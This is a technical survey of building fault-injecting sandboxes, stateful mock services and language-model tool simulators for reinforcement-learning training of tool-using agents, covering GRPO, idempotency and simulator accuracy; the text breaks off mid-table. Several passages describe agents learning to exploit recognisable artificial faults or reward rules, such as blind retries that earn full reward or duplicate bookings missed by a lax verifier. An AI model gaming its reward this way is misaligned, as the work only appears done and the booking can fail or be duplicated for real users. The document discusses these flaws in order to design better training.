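# The engineering cost of fault-injecting sandboxes for training AI agents by reinforcement learning

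## What a fault-injecting training sandbox is and where its costs arise

A fault-injecting training sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an AI agent practises tasks while some of the services it depends on are deliberately made to fail. The agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search function or a booking system, by writing structured requests. Its commands and tools run inside the sandbox, which is a container or virtual machine. Developers train the agent by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the model's weights are updated to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

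Before language-model agents existed, engineers at Netflix made a practice of deliberately breaking parts of their own production systems to see whether the rest would keep working. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) used the same method to test language-model agents. The case for injecting faults during training as well rests on a difference between training and deployment. According to *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), developers typically train agents with reliable tools, but a deployed agent meets timeouts, invalid credentials, changed data formats and third-party services that its developer does not control.

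### From a task to a training signal

Gupta defines a task as having four parts: a plain-language instruction, a starting state, a set of tools, and a verifier, which is a function that compares the starting state with the final one and returns 1 or 0. In a flight-booking task, for example, the instruction is to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Berlin on a given date for a named passenger. The agent has tools to search flights, hold a seat, confirm a booking and fetch the itinerary. When the agent stops, the verifier checks only whether the reservation records contain a confirmed entry for the right flight under the right name, not what the agent wrote along the way.

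A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the reward. During a rollout, the model writes a tool call (the tool's name and arguments, as structured text), and the surrounding program executes the call and adds the output to the model's context before the model writes the next one. The recorded sequence of actions and observations is the trajectory. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process. Actions change the environment's true state (which seats are free, what the database holds), but the agent receives only observations that depend on that state. The distinction matters for faults because an engineer can corrupt either the state or the observations.

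A reward of 1 or 0 still has to become a change in the weights. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It runs the same task G times, which makes a rollout group, and gives rollout *i*, with reward *r*ᵢ, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory that the second network would need. If two of eight booking attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about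 +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

When only the outcome earns a reward, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent handles a failed call perfectly and then misspells the passenger's name, the update discourages the recovery along with the misspelling. When all the rewards in a group are alike, the numerator of the advantage formula is zero for every rollout. The group then contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its rollouts were wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) explains. Li and colleagues' version of the formula adds a small constant to the denominator, which would otherwise be zero too. If a fault is so severe that all eight attempts fail, the compute used for those rollouts therefore produces almost no learning.

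### The path of one booking request

When an agent has found a flight and calls the tool that confirms the booking, a function in the sandbox turns the call into an HTTP request and sends it over the network. The service's code checks the caller's credentials, counts its recent requests and tries to reserve the seat. The response returns the same way and reaches the agent as text. The service stores seats, reservations and request counts as state, and everything runs on a host machine with limited memory, disk and processor time.

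This time the response is "429 Too Many Requests". The standard *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines this code to mean that one user has sent too many requests in a given time. The response may include a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait, which is 3,600 in the standard's example. The agent should wait and then send the same booking again, so it needs a way to wait, such as a sleep command. Without one, it can only retry immediately or do something else.

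An engineer who wants this failure to happen on purpose has five places to put it.

| Place | How the engineer produces the fault | What becomes of the booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool wrapper | Code around the booking function returns a "too many requests" message in place of a result | No request leaves the sandbox, and no reservation exists |
| Network | An intercepting proxy returns status 429 before the request reaches the service | No reservation exists, but the tool's own error handling has run |
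| Service code | A rule in a mock service (code that stands in for the real one) returns 429 for this call | The service refuses the booking and can log the refusal |
| Service state | The engineer sets the stored request count to its limit before the rollout starts | The service's normal rule refuses the booking until the count resets |
| Host | The engineer starves or kills the service's process, which yields a timeout or a refused connection, not a 429 | The reservation may or may not exist |

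The work is easier higher up the table. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) places its interceptors between the agent and each resource it calls, so the agent's own code needs no change. Gupta's wrapper is a few lines long and uses a random number to select a fault or none. If a retry could fix the selected fault, the wrapper returns an error message without running the tool. For any other fault, it runs the tool and alters the response.

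A fault injected at a lower layer is more consistent with everything else the agent can observe. If a wrapper around the booking tool returns a 429 (rate-limit error), a call to the search tool may still succeed, even if the real airline counts both calls against the same limit. Setting the request counter in the service's state to its maximum blocks both tools, and both recover together.

### Faults that announce themselves and faults that do not

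*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) injects seven types of fault. Four of them make up 90% of the draws, and each explicitly signals a failure. These are a timeout, a refused connection, a status 429 and a status 500, the general code for an error inside the server. The other three are truncated, malformed and empty responses.

An error does not always show whether the agent's action took effect. The agent can safely assume that a booking did not go through after a 429, but not after a timeout. A draft standard from the IETF, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, describes the problem: a client whose request to create a record times out does not know whether the server created the record or whether it can safely try again. Retrying a flight booking blindly may buy a second ticket, so it is safer to fetch the itinerary first. Simple injectors omit this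 uncertainty. Chen and colleagues' *Bench2Robust* has six explicit faults, including timeouts, and all six suppress the call and leave the state unchanged. Gupta's wrapper treats a timeout the same way. Retrying after a timeout is always harmless in such an environment, so training there gives the agent no reason to check whether the first request succeeded, as it would need to with a real airline.

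A silent fault looks like a success. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a plausible but wrong output, valid in format, replaces the correct one and raises no error. In *Bench2Robust*, the silent faults are partial data, stale values and factual errors, and the tool runs normally while only the observation changes. In the booking task, the search results might stop just before the cheapest flight or show yesterday's fare.

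Whether the agent could have recovered from this depends on what it sees afterwards. *SSCBench* (2026) notes that later tool calls may contradict the wrong result in time, only after it has influenced the execution, or never. If every later search also hides the cheapest flight, the agent could not have found it whatever it did, and the zero reward reflects only the fault.

Faults differ in how long they last as well as in whether they are visible. Gupta labels each fault type by whether a retry can succeed. A retry can succeed after an ordinary 429 but not when the rate limit takes the form of a suspended account. Chen and colleagues build three scenarios around the same distinction. In the first, the original tool stays usable and retrying works. In the second, that tool is down for the whole rollout, so the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, neither retrying nor switching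 works, and the agent should give up and escalate to a person. If every fault in the training set cleared on the next call, an agent that retried everything would look robust.

### Why training seldom runs against live services

Most training can't practically use the real service as a source of realistic failures, partly because of the price. Duffel, a company that sells flight booking through an API (an interface for programs), charges a fee for every confirmed order and a further fee once a customer exceeds 1,500 searches per booking. A half-trained agent could incur the second fee because it is likely to search a lot and book very little.

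Rate limits become a constraint sooner. *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a web search API typically takes 2 to 3 seconds per query, with limits such as 100 queries a minute. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses training batches of 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts per batch. Assuming a modest five searches per rollout, one batch would need 10,240 calls, which would take about an hour and forty minutes at 100 queries a minute.

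Training on a live system also has side effects, since a successful booking takes a real seat and charges a real card. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) notes that web agents can submit, delete or send things by mistake, and that online services are hard to copy in batches. The lack of copies is a problem for GRPO because its comparison within a group assumes that all eight rollouts faced the same task. On a shared live service, a rollout that takes the last cheap seat changes the task for the other seven.

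Live tools can also change their answers. *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a verifier's correct answer comes from one observed response, so if the tool later returns something different, a right answer can be scored as wrong. Services can also shut down. PhocusWire, a travel-industry news outlet, reported that the travel-technology company Amadeus would close its self-service developer portal and disable its API keys on 17 July 2026, and Amadeus archived its public code for those APIs that day. Its enterprise APIs remain available. *ParaAgent* (2026) cites privacy as another objection to live tools.

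Live services can still be useful in training. *PhoneBuddy* (2026), which trains agents to use phones, keeps a late stage of training on real apps because they show failures that imitations cannot fully reproduce, such as permission prompts and behaviour that depends on the user's account. It uses real apps selectively because rollouts are slower, state is harder to reset and some actions are irreversible. Engineers also cannot control when a live service fails. To make the agent's third call return a 429 (rate-limit) error, for example, they would need to put a wrapper or proxy in front of the service.

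### The five costs

Replacing the live service moves the expense elsewhere, most visibly to building the stand-in. Ren and colleagues note that even ordinary tool integration requires work on interfaces, varied response formats and debugging. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) likewise identifies expert labour as a limit on custom tool environments. Fault injection adds to this work. For a 429 to be meaningful in the booking task, the stand-in needs fares, seats, holds that expire and a request counter. Someone also has to decide for every tool which failures make sense and what state each one leaves behind.

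A simulated service needs maintenance whenever the real one changes. If the real service adds a field to its booking response or rewords its rate-limit error, the agent trains on an outdated interface until engineers update the simulation. The Amadeus closure is the extreme case, because a mock of its self-service API would still run even though the real API no longer exists.

Faults also use compute, because they lengthen rollouts. The agent makes extra model calls to retry and check its work, and the sandbox holds its memory while the agent waits. *When Agentic Executions Fail* delays tool responses by about 15 seconds, and an agent that obeyed the sample header in the 429 standard would wait an hour. The trainer cannot compute a group's advantages until every rollout in it has finished, so one long wait can delay the other seven, and this can happen in any of the thousands of sandboxes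 in a large run.

The cost of making runs reproducible is harder to estimate. If faults are drawn at random on every call, two runs of the same task differ in their faults as well as in the agent's actions. When the success rate falls between two versions of the model, an engineer can't tell whether the model got worse or the faults were harder to handle. Faults injected at the host are even harder to reproduce because their effect depends on what else the machine was doing. Training infrastructure also breaks by accident, and unless the logs separate these failures from injected ones, engineers can't distinguish a crashed sandbox from an agent that failed to handle a fault.

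Finally, injected faults can distort what the agent learns, which can spoil a run even when everything else works. Suppose eight rollouts are equally competent, but a permanent fault blocks the only booking tool in four of them. The four clean rollouts earn 1 and the four blocked ones earn 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1. The update then discourages whatever the blocked rollouts did, including a correct decision to stop and report the problem. Chen and colleagues, in *Learning to Act under Noise*, compute the mean and standard deviation separately for clean and disturbed rollouts, so the two groups are no longer compared with each other.

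A fault-injecting sandbox does not help when the agent can recognise the faults as artificial. If an injected 429 error always has the same wording and always clears after one call, the agent can earn full reward by calling again whenever it sees that message. This is about the easiest fault for an engineer to build, but the habit it teaches is useless against a service that enforces the wait time in its Retry-After header.

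## Building mock services that keep state

Many realistic failures depend on earlier events, so a mock service that reproduces them has to keep state between requests. A mock airline can enforce the wait in a Retry-After header only if it stores when it last refused the agent. A seat hold expires some minutes after the agent places it, a flight sells out because of earlier bookings, and a lost response matters because the service may already have acted on the request.

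### From a specification to a working service

Building a mock service usually starts from the real service's machine-readable specification, which lists its operations and the type of each parameter. Software can use the specification alone to accept well-formed requests, reject malformed ones and return responses in the correct format. This is the simplest form of service virtualization, which imitates a service's interface and behaviour from its specification or from recorded traffic. In the booking task, such a mock would return a plausible confirmation number for any booking. If the agent then fetched the itinerary, it would get an unrelated example reservation, because the mock doesn't save the booking.

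*CompoWorld* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes building practice services from specifications written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. In the paper's formal terms, those of a Markov decision process, a specification supplies the set of actions but leaves out the possible states, the transition function (how an action changes the state) and the observation function (what the agent sees afterwards). For example, an engineer can't tell from a parameter list how long a hold lasts, such as 20 minutes, or whether searches and bookings count against the same rate limit. Engineers have to get those rules from documentation, experiments on the live service or guesswork.

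*Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to build mock services that keep state. The pipeline generates ten tasks that a user of the service might want done, then designs a database that supports all ten. It fills the database with sample records and writes the tools that read and change them. The services average 18.5 tables, 129 records and 35 tools. Each database is a single SQLite file.

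A mock of the airline could store flights and reservations in two tables. Its booking function, in Python, might look like this, together with a second function that injects timeouts:

```python
def book(db, flight, passenger):
    with db:  # save both changes below, or neither
        seats = db.execute(
            "SELECT seats FROM flights WHERE id = ?", (flight,)).fetchone()[0]
        if seats == 0:
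            return {"status": 409, "error": "sold out"}
        db.execute(
            "UPDATE flights SET seats = seats - 1 WHERE id = ?", (flight,))
        db.execute(
            "INSERT INTO reservations VALUES (?, ?)", (flight, passenger))
    return {"status": 201}

def book_with_fault(db, flight, passenger, fault):
    if fault == "timeout before write":
        return {"error": "request timed out"}
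    result = book(db, flight, passenger)
    if fault == "timeout after write":
        return {"error": "request timed out"}
    return result
```

Every rollout has to begin from the same state, so each one gets a fresh copy of the database, which also prevents rollouts from changing each other's data. Wang and colleagues start 1,024 isolated copies at every training step, for 64 tasks with 16 rollouts each.

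Copying the database does not reset everything. The example calendar service in Yang and colleagues' paper timestamps each changed event by calling a time function. If that function reads the machine's clock, two rollouts with identical actions will end in slightly different states. Randomly generated booking references cause the same problem. For repeatable runs, the mock also needs a simulated clock and a fixed random seed.

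### Two timeouts with the same message

The `fault` argument in the code comes from the fault plan, the rule that sets which calls fail and how. Its two timeouts return the same text, but the first leaves the database unchanged, while the second leaves a confirmed reservation and one fewer seat. The outcome therefore depends on what the agent does next.

| What the agent does after the timeout | Timeout before the write | Timeout after the write |
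| --- | --- | --- |
| Sends the booking again at once | One reservation | Two reservations |
| Assumes that the booking worked | No reservation | One reservation |
| Fetches the itinerary and books only if it is empty | One reservation | One reservation |

Suppose a fraction *q* of the injected timeouts come after the write. An agent that retries blindly gets the right result with probability 1 − *q*, while one that checks first always gets it. When *q* is zero, as in simple injectors that suppress the call, both agents get the right result, but the blind retry takes one fewer call. Some reward functions then favour the blind retry. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform built at Uber that reduces the reward when a rollout takes more steps than a reference solution. If the extra call lowers the reward by a small amount *c*, checking gives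 a higher average reward only when *q* is larger than about *c*.

The after-write timeout also requires a stricter verifier that checks for exactly one confirmed entry with the right flight and name. If the verifier only checks that such an entry exists, an agent that bought two tickets will get full reward. Arora and colleagues compare the final state with the reference answer as multisets, in which repeated items count. They also compare the number of records at the start and end, which would catch a duplicate booking.

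Fetching the itinerary doesn't always prevent a double booking, because a slow service may still be processing the first request when the agent checks. The agent finds no reservation and books again, and both requests go through. The mock needs a queue of pending writes in addition to its tables to reproduce this failure. The agent needs support from the service to recover from it safely.

### Idempotency keys

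An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Booking a flight is not idempotent, but a service can make it so with an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to the request. The service stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored result instead of booking again. To support this, the mock needs one more table, in which each key must be unique.

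How the key is generated matters as much as how the service handles it. If the tool function generates a new key at every call, the agent's retry looks like a new purchase and produces a second ticket. If the function computes the key from the flight and passenger alone, a passenger who cancels and then deliberately books the same flight again will have the second booking ignored as a retry. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) avoids both problems by hashing the content of the request together with an identifier that stays the same across retries but changes with each new intended action.

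Xu tested how well such protections work when a tool call is interrupted. He collected 96 responses from language models in 24 constructed cases and replayed them through several versions of the software that executes an agent's tool calls. The calls went to a small SQLite service that could add an alert, update a ticket or change a case's status. A separate log recorded what actually happened in the service. Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes before and after an operation took effect, in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux.

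The full version kept a durable ledger of intended actions, used idempotency keys and, after a crash, queried the target to find out what had happened. In 200 known cases where the software crashed after the effect or a request arrived twice, the full version never repeated the effect, while each of the three simpler versions repeated it in 117. Xu later ran separate trials in which the response was lost or delayed after the effect, as in the booking example's after-write timeout. There, the full version repeated the effect in 0 of 100 cases and the simpler versions in 66 of 100.

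The 66 divide cleanly by operation. The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update but none of the status changes, because the target accepted a status change only if the current status was the expected one. An airline's booking system can have the same protection by accident. If confirming a booking uses up the seat hold, a blind retry gets "hold not found" and buys nothing. But an agent that takes this error to mean the booking failed, and starts again with a new hold, still ends up with two tickets.

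Xu's title refers to a version that kept the ledger and the keys but did not query the target after a crash. It produced no duplicates, but in all 100 known cases where the crash came after the action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. Keys make a retry safe, but the system or agent still has to retry or check the target's state. An agent using a mock service therefore needs a working way to read its state, such as the itinerary tool, and an outage that blocks both reads and writes is a much harder fault than one that blocks only writes.

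The exact rates are weak evidence because they come from a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed and that reuses the same 24 cases throughout. The software around the agent handled all the retries, so no model chose what to do after a fault. The experiment therefore shows which outcomes a stateful service can produce, but not whether a model can learn to handle them.

The protection greatly reduced throughput. On Linux, the full version completed 42 operations a second and the simplest completed 319. On Windows, the figures were 3 and 21. Xu did not measure how much each mechanism contributed to the slowdown. A training mock can probably avoid much of the overhead, since its database only has to survive until the verifier has read it. But the mock has to copy the real airline's policy on keys. If the mock honours them and the airline doesn't, the agent learns that retrying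 is safe when it isn't.

### What the code costs

Libraries of hand-written environments tend to be small. Wang and colleagues count three environments in τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, with an average of 22.7 tools. That may be enough for a test but not for general training. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model on 10 of their own environments, its performance fell sharply, probably because it overfitted. Its performance improved with 100 environments and again with 526. In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of similar size to imitate recorded solutions and found that it improved most steeply between 0 and 20 environments and more slowly after that.

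Wang and colleagues' environments average 1,985 lines of code. If an engineer finished and tested 100 lines a day, one environment would take about 20 working days, and 526 would take roughly 40 years of work. This estimate is crude, but it explains why developers now have language models write the code.

Song and colleagues start from existing collections of tasks and have a model infer what kind of system each task belongs to. The model plans the system's state, rules and tools, then writes a Python class with one method per tool. A testing agent that can't see the code makes 100 calls, some deliberately invalid. A checking agent reads the tool's code, the result and the change in state, and judges whether each call behaved as it should. Song and colleagues discard environments that score below 0.85.

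*Agent-World* (2026) puts more effort into the data. A research agent searches the web for real records on each theme and expands the database over several rounds. A coding agent then writes the tools and tests for them. Yang and colleagues add a second agent session that uses only the specification to write tests meant to break the code, because the agent that wrote the code may overlook the same problems when testing it.

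| Source | Environments or services kept | Average tools in each | Condition for keeping the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | 191 | 18.6 | At least 85% of 100 test calls behave correctly |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 35.1 | The code runs, after up to five rounds of repair |
| *Agent-World* | 1,978 | About 10 | Each tool compiles and passes more than half of its tests |
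| Yang and colleagues | 448 | 22.6 | Each tool passes its author's tests and the independent ones |

A high survival rate for environments can result from an easy test. *Agent-World* kept 1,978 of just over 2,000 environments, but each needed only one working tool and one valid test to stay in. In Wang and colleagues' work, more than 85% of the generated components ran on the first attempt and the average component needed 1.13 attempts, but the team tolerated failures in up to 10% of the output at each stage to save money.

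Model use costs little. Song and colleagues report $1.02 per environment, three quarters of it for the 100 rounds of testing, and about 6 cents per scenario (a starting state, a task and its checks). At those rates, their 191 environments and roughly 7,000 scenarios would cost about $640. Discarded attempts also cost money, so a usable environment costs twice as much if only half the attempts pass. Wang and colleagues report $57.09 per 100 samples, or about 57 cents per environment if a sample is one environment. Designing the tool interfaces cost more than writing the code behind them.

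These sums leave out the engineers who build the pipeline and check its output. Wang and colleagues had two language models inspect 100 of their environments, and one found bugs in 74% while the other found them in 83%. Most of the bugs involved unusual inputs that the code did not handle or operations that broke the database's rules. An engineer who spent two hours reviewing each of the 526 training environments would need more than six months.

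The same two models classified 12% to 14% of the tasks in these environments as blocked by bugs, compared with 47% to 57% in those of Song and colleagues. The comparison comes from a competitor, but such a gap is plausible even after strict testing of individual calls, because errors accumulate over a task. If a task needs ten calls and each works 95% of the time, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

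Bugs are especially damaging when agents are being trained to handle faults. Wang and colleagues report an environment error rate of around 4% during training, mostly internal errors triggered by specific agent behaviour. If this is a share of rollouts, about 41 of the 1,024 in each step hit an unplanned failure. If faults were injected into 5% of rollouts, accidental ones would be nearly as common. Their verifier labels rollouts with accidental failures separately, which keeps the logs usable, but it gives them zero reward, the same as for an agent's mistake.

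A generated service can pass every test and still not be faithful to the real one, because the tests compare the code with its own description or with the specification, and neither contains the real service's undocumented behaviour. Li and colleagues find in their survey that researchers have established ways to evaluate the correctness of environments, but that ways to evaluate their fidelity remain underdeveloped.

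### Which faults generated services can express

Generated code reproduces failures well when they follow from the request and the stored records. The calendar service of Yang and colleagues returns a 400 error for a missing event identifier and a 404 for an unknown event. The environments of Song and colleagues average between four and five domain rules each, so a tool can also refuse a request that is well formed but forbidden, such as a booking on a full flight. These errors are consistent with everything else the agent can observe, and they require no extra work. However, the agent mostly learns from them to correct its own requests, not to cope with a service that fails on a correct request.

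Mock services often leave out access failures. Wang and colleagues assume that the user has already logged in and omit authentication from both the tasks and the database, so a token can't expire and an account can't lose a permission halfway through a task. Song and colleagues say their environments do not simulate latency, network fluctuations or error patterns.

Another limit comes from how services combine. Yang and colleagues build tasks that span several services, such as a calendar, email and a forum. In their formal model, an action on one service changes only that service's state, according to its own rules. An outage in a separate payment service therefore can't make a booking fail, and one outage can't disable two services at once. The state also changes only when the agent acts, so no other customer can take the last seat while the agent is deciding. An engineer who wants such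 events has to add a shared record of outages that every service reads, or a schedule of outside events tied to the simulated clock.

A missing fault takes more work to add if it needs new state. Timeouts are easy to add because `book_with_fault` doesn't depend on the code inside `book`. The same few lines could wrap every tool in a library, and the after-write version works wherever the underlying service keeps state. Rate limits and expiring credentials need new tables and rules, which a coding agent could write if prompted to. A half-finished write, in which the seat disappears but no reservation exists, requires a change inside the booking function because the `with db` line prevents this.

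All 448 mock services of Yang and colleagues return errors in the same JSON format, so a task can combine any of them. However, an agent trained on them learns only one error format, while real services use many. Arora and colleagues write failure states, missing data and ambiguous responses into each domain's workflows, which requires someone who knows how that domain fails.

Some tools cannot be written in code because they depend on an outside system or another model's output. These make up 7.1% of the 10,130 tools in Yang and colleagues' library, and a language model writes their responses instead. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes this as trading determinism for generality. A simulator model can imitate a search engine that nobody could rebuild in code, but it may give different answers to the same request.

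## Using a language model to simulate the service

An engineer can have a language model write each tool's responses instead of writing code for the tool. This simulator model receives the agent's call, the tool's schema (its description, parameters and output format) and usually some history of earlier calls. It then writes a result or an error that the service might have returned. The booking tool needs only a schema and a prompt, but every tool call requires a model call. Unless the engineer stores the airline's state separately, a reservation exists only as text in the simulator's prompt.

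*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts MirrorAPI among the few earlier systems of this kind. MirrorAPI, also from 2025, modelled more than 7,000 real APIs. Simia, from the same year, used reasoning models to write tool feedback for agent training. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) credits Simia with establishing that the approach is practical.

Coverage has grown since then. Castellani and colleagues generated 73,883 usable tools, and *ParaAgent* collects 50,011 real tool interfaces. The largest coded library in the previous section has about 35,000 tools. Simulation covers only about twice as many, and its bigger advantage is with tools that can't be coded at all.

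### Rules, a model and a cache

*ParaAgent* divides the simulation among three components. Each call goes first to a rule layer, which checks that the tool exists and that the parameters fit the schema, and injects errors such as rate limits and network failures. Because code produces these faults, an engineer can set their rate and log each one. *ParaAgent* lists a rate of 5% for generating the demonstrations that the agent imitates before reinforcement learning. The demonstrations average 3.54 tool calls, so if the rate applies to each call, about one demonstration in six contains an injected error.

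A model with 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 241,949 request-response pairs, writes the responses to valid calls. The paper calls these pairs real-world, which is not entirely accurate, because 10,000 of them come from Simia and the team used language models to clean and complete the data. The pairs cover at most about 12,000 distinct APIs, less than a quarter of the library. For the rest, the model has only the schema and what it learned from other tools. Even the largest source supplies only 11 pairs per API on average, too few to show how each API behaves during a rate limit, an outage and a login failure.

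The response model can also produce errors of its own, because its prompt lists NetworkError and PermissionError among the permitted responses. The agent may therefore encounter a network failure that the rule layer didn't inject, so the logs have to record which component produced each error.

The cache starts with real responses and adds the simulator's outputs as training proceeds. When a request matches a stored one, the agent gets the stored response, which saves running the simulator. But the cache can also make a simulator's mistake permanent. If it stores an invented network error, every later rollout that sends the same request gets the same error. *Firefly* also combines recordings with a model.

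A cache that matches on the request alone can also return an outdated response after the agent changes the service's state. Suppose an agent fetches an empty itinerary, books a flight and fetches the itinerary again. Both fetches are identical, so the cache returns the empty itinerary twice, and a careful agent books a second ticket. To avoid this, the engineer could add a version number to the cache key and increase it after every write.

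### Sharing answers between rollouts of a task

A simulator without a memory can answer the same request differently in two rollouts. A search might return a cheap direct flight in one and nothing in the other. If the first agent then succeeds and the second fails, GRPO reinforces the search in the first rollout and discourages the identical search in the second.

*Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a table of past calls and responses that all rollouts of a task share. The simulator's prompt contains the whole table. If the simulator finds an equivalent earlier call, it repeats the stored response. Otherwise it writes a new response, and the software adds the call and response to the table.

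The table can fit in the prompt because each task has its own small toolset, with 4.1 tools on average. If every call were different, 16 rollouts of about ten calls each would produce about 160 entries. After training, the table averaged 30.1 entries, so most calls must have repeated earlier ones. Lyu and colleagues credit the table with a significant improvement in training stability, but they don't report a run without it for comparison.

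The table keeps answers consistent only within a run. A new run that starts with an empty table may get different answers, so an engineer who wants to repeat a run has to save its table. Two rollouts that make the same new call at the same moment can also get different answers, unless the software makes one wait for the other.

Temporary faults conflict with this design because the same request should fail once and succeed later. If the table stores an injected 429, every retry of that request in the rollout group fails. The injector should therefore sit in front of the table, so the table never stores its errors.

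The opposite problem occurs when a response is lost and the agent retries the booking. The table repeats the original confirmation, including the reference number, so a blind retry is always safe, as if the airline honoured idempotency keys.

### Errors that nobody scheduled

Castellani and colleagues split each simulated call into two stages. In the first, ordinary code checks the parameters' names and types, and a language model checks for less mechanical errors, such as a date range that runs backwards. The model also compares the call with a record of the task's current state. If the call passes, the second stage generates the result.

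The team checked 200 responses by hand and found 94% correct. They also ran 161 calls to tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as code, and the simulator's output agreed with the code's on 151 (94%).

In a larger audit, a language-model judge scored eight to ten test calls per tool. The paper gives two overall accuracies, 94% and 86%. The error counts per tool fit 94% (57% of tools had no errors and 32% had one), but the breakdown by type of call fits 86%.

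| Type of test call | Responses judged correct |
| --- | --- |
| Missing or wrongly typed parameter | 95.9% |
| Well-formed call that breaks one of the tool's rules | 83.6% |
| Fully valid call | 82.5% |

In 58.3% of its mistakes, the simulator returned an error for a valid call. In another 31.5%, the status was right but the content was wrong, and in 10% the simulator accepted a call that it should have refused. Castellani and colleagues trace many of the failures on valid calls to incomplete schemas, which leave the simulator to infer how the tool should behave.

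Invented errors made up between 3.5% and 8% of all responses in the audit, depending on which overall accuracy is right. The rate that *ParaAgent* lists for deliberate errors falls in the same range. Invented errors would probably be less common in training than in the audit, which tested difficult calls on purpose. The team also removed tools with more than one mistake, which reduced the library from 85,447 tools to 73,883. Even so, an engineer who schedules faults in 5% of calls can't assume that the agent will see faults in only 5%.

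Castellani and colleagues regard this pattern of mistakes as favourable, because their pipeline can detect a false refusal and generate the response again. That is harder during training with injected faults, because the checker would need the fault plan to distinguish injected errors from false refusals. Checking would also add another model call. When the library was built, the audit used about 943,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per environment, 28 times as many as generating the environment.

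### Losing track of state

Liu and colleagues tested simulators on 400 tool calls from 167 of the coded environments that Song and colleagues' pipeline produced. They could get the correct result of each call by running the environment's code. For each call, they gave seven frontier models the tool's code, the call and the complete state before it, and asked for the response text and a list of changes to the state. This is easier than simulating a whole rollout, where the model may have to work out the current state from the history.

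The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for calls that made one change and at most 4% for calls that made five. Booking a seat could easily involve four changes: a new reservation, one fewer available seat, a used-up hold and a higher request count.

These figures probably overstate the practical problem. Liu and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if the entire state matched, including timestamps that no model could know without running the code. When they grouped samples by number of changes, some groups had as few as four samples. They also ran the models in the main comparison without extended reasoning, and newer models may do better.

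The errors are hard to notice, though, because the response often looks right. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right response text in 50% to 64% of their wrong predictions. A simulated airline can confirm a booking correctly without reducing the number of available seats, and the agent gets no sign of the error until a later response contradicts the first.

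Specialised training helped a little. A model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned by Liu and colleagues, predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of the 400 cases, compared with 42.3% for the best frontier model. Its accuracy was also close to zero on calls with five or more changes.

An engineer can avoid much of this by using the simulator only for tools that only read data, such as a web search, and writing code for tools that change data. The after-write timeout in particular needs code that stores the state, because the reservation has to exist when the agent checks for it.

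### How the trained agents perform elsewhere

Despite these weaknesses, agents trained on simulated tools get better at using tools that run as code. Lyu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on simulated tools, with a small share of maths and search problems. They tested it on TAU-2 and BFCL, two benchmarks that check the final state of a coded environment. Its score rose from 15.0 to 34.5 on TAU-2's airline tasks and from 28.1 to 42.6 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks.

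Much of the gain depended on withholding task details from the agent, so that it had to ask a simulated user for them. Without this step, the airline score was 22.0, the same as after training on the maths and search problems alone. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter simulator with one of 235 billion parameters didn't improve the agent. This may mean that simulator quality matters little, or only that these tasks don't require much of it. In the team's published example, the tools transcribe a voice message, find a quotation and format a newsletter, none of which needs a complicated state.

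*ParaAgent* reports that its score on ToolBench rose from 31.9% after imitation to 49.7% after reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because the test tasks come from StableToolBench, which Castellani and colleagues classify as partly simulated by a language model. On API-Bank, whose tools run as code, success rose from 20% to 24%, or two more tasks out of 50.

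Castellani and colleagues trained models to predict the text of about 23,000 simulated trajectories, without reinforcement learning. Their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank and from 43.2% to 53.8% on the part of BFCL that they describe as using real APIs. They compared it with the same model before this training, so some of the gain may come from learning the format of tool calls. All these results measure general tool use, and none measures recovery from a timeout or an outage separately.

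### The inference behind one training step

The settings in *ParaAgent* allow a rough estimate of what the simulator adds. Each training step uses 256 tasks with 8 rollouts each, or 2,048 rollouts. A rollout can have up to 15 turns with 3 tool calls each, but the demonstrations suggest that about four calls is typical. Assume that the simulator reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 for each call, and that one accelerator running the 14-billion-parameter model reads 10,000 tokens a second and writes 2,500. With no cache, one step costs:

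| | 4 calls per rollout | 45 calls per rollout (the limit) |
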